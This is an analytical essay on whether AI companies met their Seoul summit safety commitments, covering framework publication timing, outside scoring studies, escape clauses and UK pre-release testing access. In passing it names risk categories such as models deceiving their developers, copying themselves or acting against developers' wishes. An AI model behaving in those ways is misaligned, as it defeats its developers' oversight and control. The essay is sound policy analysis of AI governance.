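Two people from the industry complained on the same day about the commitments themselves. Sara Hooker, then Cohere's vice president of research, said Cohere had concentrated on privacy and security while others wrote about "more sci fi, long-term risks", and wished policymakers luck in reconciling the results. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish developer Silo AI, said voluntary commitments added another layer of complexity for the people who build the systems. They had a point, because four of the Seoul signatories had just agreed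 to file a separate report on their safety practices under a G7 scheme by 15 April, and the EU was drafting a code of practice under which companies would provide much of the same material again. A company in that position has good reason to write a single cautious text that suits every audience.

The Midas Project (2025), a small American watchdog, made the first systematic check. It graded the sixteen original signatories and announced the results on 19 February, nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every component of the pledge. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. This test was stricter than checking whether companies published on time, since a company could meet the deadline and still leave out something it had promised, such as clear thresholds.

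### Who met the deadline

On punctuality alone, the companies did better.

| Outcome | First sixteen signatories | Added on 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the pledge | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | |
| Published one by 10 February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic |
| Published a draft by 20 February 2025 | xAI | |
| Published one by March 2025, exact day unclear | | Nvidia |
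| Published another kind of document | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Nine of the original sixteen companies, or 56 per cent, had a framework on the day the summit opened. That is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty, and far above the roughly 7 per cent of governments that met the climate deadline on the same day. It is less impressive given that three of the nine already had frameworks. Of the thirteen companies that still had to write one, six did so on time.

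xAI is a matter of judgement. If a draft counts, xAI was on time or ten days late. If only a finished framework counts, it was more than six months late, because the final version appeared on 20 August 2025. The second reading seems fairer, since the companies had promised a framework that would demonstrate what they were doing, and xAI's draft described procedures that "could be used". Nvidia had three days' notice on paper, so a delay of a few weeks hardly matters.

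Few companies published late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March, and its December update counted the same twelve. None of the remaining signatories published a first framework in between. Governments that missed the climate deadline kept submitting plans for the rest of the year, with a rush before the next conference. The AI companies that missed theirs seem to have concluded, correctly, that they would face no consequences.

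In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Unless the trackers missed something from one of the other four, twelve of the twenty signatories have published frameworks, two have published substitutes and six have published neither, which makes those six "never begun" under the codes for promises.

Mistral missed the deadline, even though it is France's leading AI developer and the French government hosted the summit in Paris. If fear of embarrassment could make any company publish on time, it should have worked on Mistral. But the organisers had decided to focus the summit on other topics, so Mistral had little reason to be embarrassed.

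Some of the companies without a framework could fairly say that they no longer build frontier models. Inflection signed the pledge at Seoul even though Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff two months earlier, and falling behind does not excuse it from publishing a framework. A company that thinks the pledge no longer applies to it could say so in a one-page notice.

### The Chinese signatories

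Three of the six absentees are Chinese, and no Chinese signatory has published a framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the people behind the commitments approached Chinese companies other than Zhipu before Seoul, and cautions against reading their absence as a lack of interest. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the deadline, perhaps because the British government wanted a longer list of signatories for Paris.

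Chinese companies have signed similar promises at home. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recounts, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, agreed to safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The organisers updated the text in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and five more companies signed. That month, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a full risk management framework, with warning levels and red lines, for developers to adopt.

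There is little evidence that Chinese companies now time their safety commitments to the Shanghai conference instead of the AI summits. The original commitments came out in December, far from the conference date. The laboratory's framework is a template, and so far none of the large Chinese companies has published its own version. The Shanghai conference has produced joint statements, much as the Seoul summit did, but not the individual documents that were supposed to follow.

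Regulation may explain better than the summit dates why some Chinese developers have no safety framework. Since August 2023, Chinese developers have had to register their public-facing generative models with the authorities and pass a security assessment before release. A company that already answers to a regulator in private gains little from explaining itself to the public, and it may run some risk by setting red lines that the government has not. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for extreme risks. Signing the Seoul pledge made no visible difference in China. Zhipu signed it but has no framework, and neither do DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed.

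### How surprising the clustering is

If each company had picked its date at random, with every day equally likely, how often would so many first frameworks have been published just before a summit?

The first framework appeared in September 2023, and METR's list is complete to December 2025. That period, from 1 September 2023 to 31 December 2025, has 853 days. It contains three summits. If the window before each is the thirty days that end with the opening day, the windows cover 90 days, and a random date falls inside one of them with probability

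p = 90 / 853 ≈ 0.1055.

With twelve companies, the expected number publishing inside a window is 12 × 0.1055, or about 1.3 (10.6 per cent). Six companies (50 per cent) did so: Google DeepMind before Seoul, and Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon before Paris. This count leaves out xAI and Nvidia, whose exact dates are uncertain.

The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k companies inside the windows as C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k companies out of twelve. For k = 6 this is

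924 × 0.1055⁶ × 0.8945⁶ ≈ 0.00065.

The chance of six or more out of twelve is about 0.00072, or 1 in 1,400. If xAI's first draft came out by 10 February, the count is seven and the chance falls to about 1 in 14,000.

These odds greatly overstate the case. The formula assumes that the twelve companies' publication dates were independent, but most of the February group had signed the same promise with the same due date. A crude correction is to treat all seven companies that published around Paris as one event. That leaves six events (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and the Paris group), two of which fall inside a window. The chance of two or more out of six is about 1 in 8, which is unremarkable.

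That correction probably goes too far. If the deadline led seven companies to publish in the same fortnight, their clustering is the effect in question, and counting them once discards most of it. Neither figure measures that effect. The 1-in-1,400 result rules out only the idea that companies publish on random days, which nobody believed about companies that had promised a date.

The odds also depend on the length of the window, and anyone choosing thirty days today has already seen where the dates fall. All six documents fit inside a ten-day window too, which would give odds of roughly 1 in 700,000. A sixty-day window also includes Anthropic's first policy and gives odds of 1 in 190. The result deserves little weight because an arbitrary choice can change the odds by a factor of several thousand, and twelve companies are too few to set part of the data aside for a fairer test.

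### Whether the deadline caused the documents

Better evidence comes from individual companies, some of which openly tied their frameworks to Seoul. Meta states in the opening section of its framework that the document is in line with the commitments it signed in May 2024. In Paris, Hooker described Cohere's framework as a response to the commitments, and METR describes the documents from IBM and Samsung in the same way. This is only weak evidence that the commitments caused the frameworks, because a company can easily mention a pledge in a text it would have written anyway.

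Meta, Microsoft and Amazon provide stronger evidence. All three answered the British government's questions in October 2023, including the one about capability scaling, so they knew what a framework was and that governments wanted one. None of them published one for fifteen months, and then all three did within eight days, at the very end of the period they had agreed to. It is hard to explain that timing except by the deadline. The EU was also drafting its code, but the drafting was due to run until May, and a company working to that timetable would have had good reason to wait for the final text.

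G42's framework is perhaps the clearest example of one that would not exist without the summit deadline. Campos (2025), who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, mentions in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI co-wrote the framework. Since G42 brought in outsiders to help write its policy, it probably did not already have a finished one.

Other companies needed no deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI published before the pledge existed. Magic, a small American start-up that builds coding models, published in the summer of 2024, when no summit was near and about seven months before it signed the pledge. Naver signed at Seoul and published within three months, although it had nine, so the pledge may well have prompted it but the due date did not. It is unclear how much the deadline influenced Google DeepMind's second version. The company had said in May 2024 that it aimed to put its first framework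 into practice by early 2025, so a revision around then was likely, though the summit probably determined the exact week.

Comparing signatories with companies that never signed is of little use for judging whether the pledge led companies to publish frameworks. All twelve companies with frameworks are signatories, but almost every company near the frontier outside China signed, leaving few non-signatories for comparison. In China, neither signatories nor non-signatories published frameworks.

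I think the Paris deadline affected each group of companies differently. It does not explain the first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Magic. It very probably explains the timing for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, bringing their documents forward by at least several months, since European and Californian law would soon have required something similar. It is probably the reason G42 and Cohere have frameworks at all. It had no visible effect on six signatories.

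### Updates, model cards and New Delhi

Revisions do not cluster around summits, which suggests that summits have no general effect on when companies publish safety documents. Of the fourteen updates in the table, counting Anthropic's three in spring 2026 separately, only Google DeepMind's of February 2025 falls in the thirty days before a summit. That is 7 per cent, slightly less than one would expect from random dates. None of the eight versions of Anthropic's policy for which METR gives dates came out in such a window.

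Other events set the pace of revision, including the approach of the first legal deadlines in 2025 and 2026 and the release of new models. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the company's rewritten framework on 8 April 2026, together with a safety report for its new model, Muse Spark. Meta could have presented the framework to governments at the New Delhi summit, which had closed nearly seven weeks earlier, but it evidently wanted to release the framework with the model.

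Model cards follow products even more closely. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is dated 24 February 2025, the day the model was released and two weeks after the Paris summit. OpenAI launched its deep research tool eight days before that summit and published the system card fifteen days after the summit opened. In one exception, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, but its report on the dangerous-capability tests it had run under its own policy is dated 19 May, two days before the Seoul summit. One report is weak evidence, especially from a company that publishes so many, but a company might hurry to finish this kind of document before meeting governments.

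New Delhi is the closest thing to a natural experiment. It was part of the same series of summits, with more countries than ever and many of the same companies, but no company had promised to bring a framework. None of the updates in the table appeared in the month before it, and Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy four days after it closed. Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all graded by the Future of Life Institute, had no framework before the summit and still had none in June.

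## What the documents written for summits commit companies to

The companies' safety frameworks commit them to less than they promised at Seoul. Only six of the twenty signatories have a framework that sets thresholds and provides for halting both development and deployment. Each of the six decides for itself whether the conditions for a halt have been met. Haste before the Paris summit doesn't explain this very well, because two of the three lowest-scoring frameworks came out more than five months before the deadline.

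### Scores for the Bletchley answers

The answers six companies gave the British government before the Bletchley summit were the first documents that outsiders could score. The government released them with its own list of 42 recommended practices, and within days 15 researchers, led from Cambridge, had compared the two. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave each company two points for every practice it met, one for every practice it might have met and none for the rest. They expressed the total as a percentage of the possible 84 points.

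| Company | Score | Grade | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Said little about how it collects and audits training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Had not published a scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Pointed to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Had not published its scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Gave short answers and did not mention model cards |
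| Meta | 48% | F | Did poorly on protecting model weights and preventing misuse |

Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy, the kind of document that companies would later promise at Seoul. Microsoft tied for second place without one, because scaling was only one of nine categories and a company could make up the points on ordinary computer security. Meta's low score partly reflects a disagreement over whether to release model weights. Meta lets anyone download its weights, so outsiders can study the models, but Meta can't withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

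All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too vaguely. None met the much more specific practice of preparing for the worst kinds of misuse, including by quickly withdrawing a model. The G7's compliance scores show the same pattern.

Some AI safety researchers would have given all six companies a failing grade, and thought the government had asked the wrong questions. It had asked each company to describe its own precautions, without requiring an independent assessment of how dangerous the company's work was. It had also assumed that a company could keep building stronger models until a test turned up something alarming. These critics wanted the company to show that building a stronger model was safe before doing so. One reply is that a developer may have to build a model before it can collect evidence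 about the model's safety.

The critics also doubted that anyone could learn much by comparing the answers. If one company pays up to $15,000 for a reported security flaw and another pays $20,000, the second isn't obviously safer. Even Anthropic left the hardest part of its policy for later. It promised to define the tests for its fourth safety level before training models at the third, and almost any definition would have satisfied that promise. In Anthropic's defence, detailed safeguards for much more capable models would have been guesswork in 2023.

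### Checking the frameworks against the Seoul text

The Seoul text was a better standard for scoring companies because they had agreed to it themselves, including the thresholds and the halt condition. In March 2025, METR recorded which elements each of the twelve published frameworks contained. Nine had thresholds, eight had conditions for halting deployment and seven had conditions for halting development. When METR repeated the exercise in December, the counts were nine for thresholds, nine for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

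| Company | Thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | By December | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | By December |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

The same six companies had all three elements on both dates, and the other six with frameworks each lacked at least one thing they had promised. Another eight signatories had no framework, so six of the twenty, or 30 per cent, had covered the central promises on paper ten months after the deadline.

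Cohere is the only company of the twelve with none of the three. It partly explains this in its framework, which sets aside risks such as AI systems copying themselves on the grounds that research into their likelihood is still immature. The framework concentrates on malware, discriminatory outputs and other problems that Cohere's business customers might face. That is a defensible view of what matters to those customers, but Cohere had voluntarily signed a promise about severe risks.

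METR's tables show that an element is present, which is an easy standard to meet. In March, METR credited Google DeepMind with a halt condition, although the company's framework says only that its response to a dangerous model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Whether an element is present at all can also be a matter of judgement. METR's December list includes no new version of Nvidia's framework, so METR may have found Nvidia's halt condition by reading the same text differently.

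The Seoul Commitment Tracker, a report card from The Midas Project, applied a stricter standard than METR's table. Meta has all three elements in METR's table but was among the ten companies that fell short in the tracker. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It gave some praise to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose policies dealt with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. The Midas Project presents its grades as opinion, and they are most useful as a reminder that a company can include a threshold without making clear when a model would cross it.

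### Sixty-five criteria

The most detailed study of the frameworks comes from the French non-profit SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Scores on each criterion range from 0 per cent, if the company's framework does not mention it, to 100 per cent. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

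| Company | Overall score | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | 33% | Before Seoul |
| G42 | 24% | Around Paris |
| Meta | 21% | Around Paris |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Before Seoul |
| Amazon | 18% | Around Paris |
| Microsoft | 18% | Around Paris |
| Nvidia | 16% | Around Paris |
| xAI | 16% | Around Paris |
| Magic | 11% | Summer 2024 |
| Naver | 10% | Summer 2024 |
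| Cohere | 8% | Around Paris |

The median is 18 per cent. This scale has little in common with the one on which Anthropic scored 82 per cent in 2023. The Cambridge reviewers asked whether companies followed a government's list of current good practice, while Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious standard that other industries took decades to reach. They calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best existing text on every criterion. That is a fairer target than 100, since some company has already published each piece of it.

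The frameworks are strongest on procedure. Ten of the twelve score at least 50 per cent for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. They are weakest on setting limits for risk. No company states what probability of disaster it would accept or sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. No company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

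The few numerical thresholds for severe harm in these documents differ widely. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's dollar threshold is at least a hundred times higher, although both companies signed the same promise about severe risks.

The highest score on the halt condition is 50 per cent, which Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each receive. The other eight companies score 25 per cent or less, including G42, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which have complete rows in METR's table. xAI's place among the leaders is odd because its framework says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide both whether the risk is justified and whether to act.

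Some promises in the Paris documents are much better than this. G42 promises an annual external audit of whether it follows its framework. Microsoft promises to test its models again at least every six months, to account for new techniques that improve their performance. These promises specify an action and when it will happen, so a journalist could ask G42 a year later who had done the audit. They come close to being substantive commitments, though it is harder to tell whether they require more than the companies were already doing. They may also be easy to make. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious documents easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them.

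### Early and late publishers

The frameworks published around the Paris deadline score slightly worse than the earlier ones, as would be expected if the deadline had produced rushed, empty documents. The five companies that published before 2025 average 22 per cent, and the seven that published around Paris average 17 per cent.

But Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole difference. Without them, the early publishers are Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver, which average 14 per cent, less than the Paris group. Magic and Naver had months to spare and still wrote two of the three weakest frameworks, so extra time doesn't necessarily lead a company to write a longer or firmer promise.

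Anthropic and OpenAI also differ from the others in ways unrelated to deadlines. Companies that published before anyone made them probably cared more about the subject, and they had larger safety teams. Their high scores also partly reflect what they learned after publishing their first attempts, because Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's version 2.2, from May 2025, and OpenAI's second version, from April 2025. Nobody has scored all twelve first versions on the same scale.

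G42 and Cohere are more informative, since neither would probably have a framework without the deadline. G42's framework ranked third and Cohere's ranked last. Facing the same deadline, in the same week, G42 promised annual audits and Cohere published a document with no thresholds. G42's score should be treated with some caution, because SaferAI helped write the framework and later graded it. The study discloses this, and METR independently found all three main elements in G42's text. Still, a company that hires people from the field to draft its policy will tend to score well when people from the same field grade it.

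### Google DeepMind's versions compared

Comparing documents from the same company avoids the problem that some companies care more about safety than others. Google DeepMind is the best case because it published the first two versions of its safety framework just before summits and the third when no summit was near.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, promised very little. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) called the framework "exploratory" and said that present-day models could not yet cause the harms in question. A critical review, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, points out that the text often uses "aim" and never "commit". The framework described several levels of safeguards but did not say which test result would trigger which level. It was quite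 specific about when to test, however. Google DeepMind would test a model at least every time the computing power behind it grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training, according to *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*. Naver published a very similar schedule a few months later.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), written for the Paris summit, filled the main gap. It recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research institute RAND. A model that reaches a threshold for misuse can go on general release only after a governance body has accepted a safety case, a written argument that the risk is low enough. But the main text no longer includes the fixed testing schedule and says only that Google DeepMind intends to test its strongest models "regularly".

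Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), which was not written for a summit, is vaguer in several places than the version written for one.

| Subject | Version 2.0, six days before Paris | Version 3.0, no summit near |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantially faster progress, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
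| If safeguards are not good enough | Google DeepMind may put development or deployment on hold | No such sentence |
| Who approves the response | Names three councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Safety case after release | Google DeepMind "will" update it | Google DeepMind "may" update it if monitoring makes this necessary |
| Where a safety case is needed | Before general release | Before any external release and, for AI-research risks, before large internal use |

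The last row is an improvement, because a model that automates AI research could do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Version 3.0 also adds a threshold for models that manipulate people, and commits the company to reviewing the framework at least once a year. Google DeepMind (2025) described this version as its "most comprehensive approach yet" and said it had drawn on lessons from using the earlier versions. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of the company's scores because of the vaguer wording. They note that without a list of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind was correcting mistakes or loosening its promises.

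They write that version 3.0 lets Google DeepMind justify a release by comparing its model with competitors' models, but they are slightly unfair to add that version 2.0 contained nothing of the kind. Version 2.0 already allowed the company to adjust its security level if other widely available models had similar capabilities and had not caused severe harm. Version 3.0 extends the comparison to safeguards against misuse.

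By contrast, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that the next version, from April 2026, raises the security standard for misuse and adds a lower set of thresholds that trigger action before a risk becomes severe. Like the version before it, this one was not released close to a summit.

This comparison doesn't support the idea that summits produce emptier documents. Of the two versions that Google DeepMind published just before a summit, one had hardly any commitments and the other was firmer in several respects than the version that followed. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the summits from the effect of other changes over time. By September 2025 the company's models were more capable, and a threshold of "twice the 2020–2024 rate" is much easier to publish when no model is close to it. European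 rules for frameworks had also appeared, and a company has reason to word a document more carefully once a regulator will read it.

### The escape clauses

Many of the promises come with a condition that could cancel them. Meta's first framework says it will protect its most dangerous models against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". An outside security engineer could judge what is technically feasible, but only Meta knows what is commercially practicable, because that depends on its costs and plans. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Meta has kept the promise. If thieves took a model, Meta could say that better protection would have cost too much.

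No company can spend unlimited sums on security, so some limit on cost is reasonable. British workplace law requires employers to protect their staff only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under that law, a court decides what was practicable and the employer has to prove its case, whereas Meta decides for itself whether its condition is met. The Seoul text has no such condition and mentions commercial interests only as a reason to withhold information.

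Other conditions concern rivals. The introduction to Google DeepMind's Paris version says that the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this makes the framework optional as long as one serious competitor has nothing comparable, and several signatories had published nothing. Version 3.0 replaces that sentence with a statement that the safeguards will protect society only if everyone adopts them, which does not make the company's own adoption conditional.

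Meta's halt condition contains a less obvious version of the same thing. Its thresholds apply only to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the listed disasters, so they do not apply if a competitor has already released a model that can do the same. Anthropic wrote that if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own model would add little to the risk. OpenAI's second version has a similar provision.

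Such clauses become a problem when several companies have them. Suppose one company releases a model with safeguards slightly below the level in its framework. A second company compares its own model with that one, concludes that it adds little risk, and lowers its safeguards to match. The first company then makes the same comparison for its next model. Standards fall at each step, and no company breaks a promise after the first step. Stelling and colleagues cite this worry and the reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others go ahead anyway.

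The companies' argument has some merit for misuse. If terrorists can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, they gain little from a second one. The argument is much weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because each such model could cause a disaster by itself. Google DeepMind seems to accept this distinction. Version 3.0 lists the safeguards on other companies' models among the factors in a safety case for misuse, but omits them from the list for models that accelerate AI research.

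Anthropic's clause is also better than the rest because using it creates obligations. If Anthropic lowers its safeguards on these grounds, it promises to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Outsiders would therefore have a good chance of finding out, whereas a company with Meta's wording could rely on it without telling anyone.

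Finally, several frameworks leave the final decision to the people with the most to lose from a halt. OpenAI's makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", although the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. A chief executive is an obvious choice, but most frameworks have the weakness of giving nobody else the job of objecting. Seven of the twelve score 10 per cent or less for having a person or group that can challenge management's decision.

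### The case for the companies

The companies' best defence is that the science is young. Google DeepMind admits in the third version of its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because methods are still developing. A company that commits to a precise threshold may find that the test behind it measures the wrong thing, and would then have to either halt needlessly or break its promise. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

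Their own results support this defence more in risk analysis than in governance. In risk analysis, combining the best passages from all twelve frameworks would score only 39 per cent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. In governance, the same combination would score 75 per cent, while the median company scores 20 per cent. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and a company needs no new science to name the person who can block a release. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI analysis, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 has the same weakness, since it states that escalation procedures exist but not who can stop a deployment.

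Another defence is that a vague text can still organise work inside a company. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a test result above an alert level leads to an assessment of the model, then a response plan, then a review by a senior body, though the framework doesn't fix the outcome. Stelling and colleagues say the frameworks look better suited to this kind of internal learning than to holding companies to account. Such learning may well be worth having, but the companies promised at Seoul that their frameworks would demonstrate publicly how they had kept the commitments.

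One weakness of these scores is that they reward detail. In 2023 Amazon did badly partly because its answers were short. In the later study it scored 74 per cent for security measures, the highest of any company, because it wrote nearly three pages that name particular encryption standards. Its security may be excellent, but Stelling and colleagues say they check whether a framework describes a process and cannot tell whether the process is any good. A company could therefore set its thresholds far too high without losing marks.

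Rankings also depend on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The AI Lab Watch scorecard gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, because it includes research and model cards as well as frameworks. A difference of a few points therefore means very little. The low scores overall are more robust, and even the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives no framework better than a B-minus.

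That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because many of the scorers know each other and share a view of what matters. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, co-wrote the Cambridge review. Jonas Schuett, who commented on that review, later wrote *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) with two colleagues. Siméon Campos of SaferAI led the paper that supplied the 65 criteria and co-wrote the study that applies them. METR proposed the idea of such frameworks before it began cataloguing them. All these people take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, so they will all give low marks to a company that doesn't, such as Cohere.

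A shared outlook matters much more when judging quality, such as whether a threshold is clear enough, than when judging whether a threshold exists, which the Seoul signatories had themselves accepted as a requirement. The companies also had fair warning, since the grading rubric came out five months before the Paris deadline, when most had not yet published a framework. Any company that disputes its score can answer point by point, because Stelling and colleagues have published the quotations and reasoning behind each of their 780 judgements.

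## Whether companies did what they had promised

Companies have kept several of the promises they made around the summits, but often late, and outsiders can rarely confirm the details. Anthropic and OpenAI have also strengthened their safeguards because a new model might have crossed a threshold in their safety frameworks. Both had frameworks before the Seoul pledge, so little of this was due to the summit deadline.

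| Promise | Company | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with governments on testing before release (Bletchley) | Google DeepMind | Gave the British testers early access by April 2024, but not to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 | Kept on time, then late for one model |
| The same | Anthropic, OpenAI | Gave no early access before April 2024, but did by the end of that year | Kept late |
| The same | Meta | Gave no early access before April 2024, and the government will not discuss later models | Impossible to check |
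| Report a model's capabilities and limitations (Seoul) | Google | Published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about a month after release | Kept late |
| Explain how governments take part in testing (Seoul) | Google | Explained it to a magazine five months after release | Kept late |
| Finish a draft framework by 10 May 2025 | xAI | Finished it on 20 August 2025 | Kept late |
| Add safeguards when a model may have reached a threshold (own frameworks) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Added them to new models in 2025 | Kept on time |

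### The White House promises of 2023

The broadest check of whether companies kept their promises covers commitments they made outside the summits. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed a year later. The Seoul text's list of best practices repeats nearly all of these commitments, in places word for word, and ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had already signed them. The companies' record on the earlier commitments is therefore a useful baseline.

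*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if a public document showed that it had done what the indicator described.

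OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 76.7. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3 per cent (54 in the abstract of the conference paper by Wang and colleagues).

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
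| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The figure for labels is misleading because half the companies received the points despite making no models that produce audio or images. Without the labelling commitment, the overall average falls to about 47 per cent.

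Wang and colleagues contradict themselves about the data firm Palantir's score for weight security, so the average across companies is either 17 or 23 per cent. They list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives the lower average, but it has full marks in their table of results, which gives the higher one. The discrepancy matters little here because Palantir never signed the Seoul pledge. Either way, most companies had published nothing to show that they protected their weights.

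A company with good security could still score zero, because the companies had promised to protect their weights, not to describe how, and too much description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators from public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. For most of the companies, the right code for this promise is "impossible to check".

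Public reporting is a fairer test, because a company that promised to publish and published nothing has clearly broken its promise. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Describing capabilities helps sell a model, so companies would do it even without a pledge.

The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect, because the White House had never defined what "protecting children" required.

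A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed a company's behaviour. The companies that signed in July 2023 average 69 per cent and those that signed in September average 45, although both groups had at least fifteen months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that, six months after making a pledge, companies report what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway. The ten companies that also signed at Seoul average 63 per cent, so it was probably too optimistic to expect them to carry out and document everything in the Seoul text.

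### Early access for the British testers

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, at the Bletchley summit. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models before and after release. He said companies should not be the only judges of whether their own models are safe.

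The published text is much weaker than Sunak's description. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI among the participants, who "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. The statement sets no date and does not oblige any company to hand over a model. It gives governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries", which for Britain meant little beyond Google DeepMind's work in London.

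In April 2024 the news site Politico reported that companies were not providing the access Sunak had described. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released models without first sharing them with the institute, and only Google DeepMind had given early access. Anthropic had recently released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". One difficulty is that developers often adjust a model until shortly before launch, so outsiders must either test an unfinished version or ask the company to wait.

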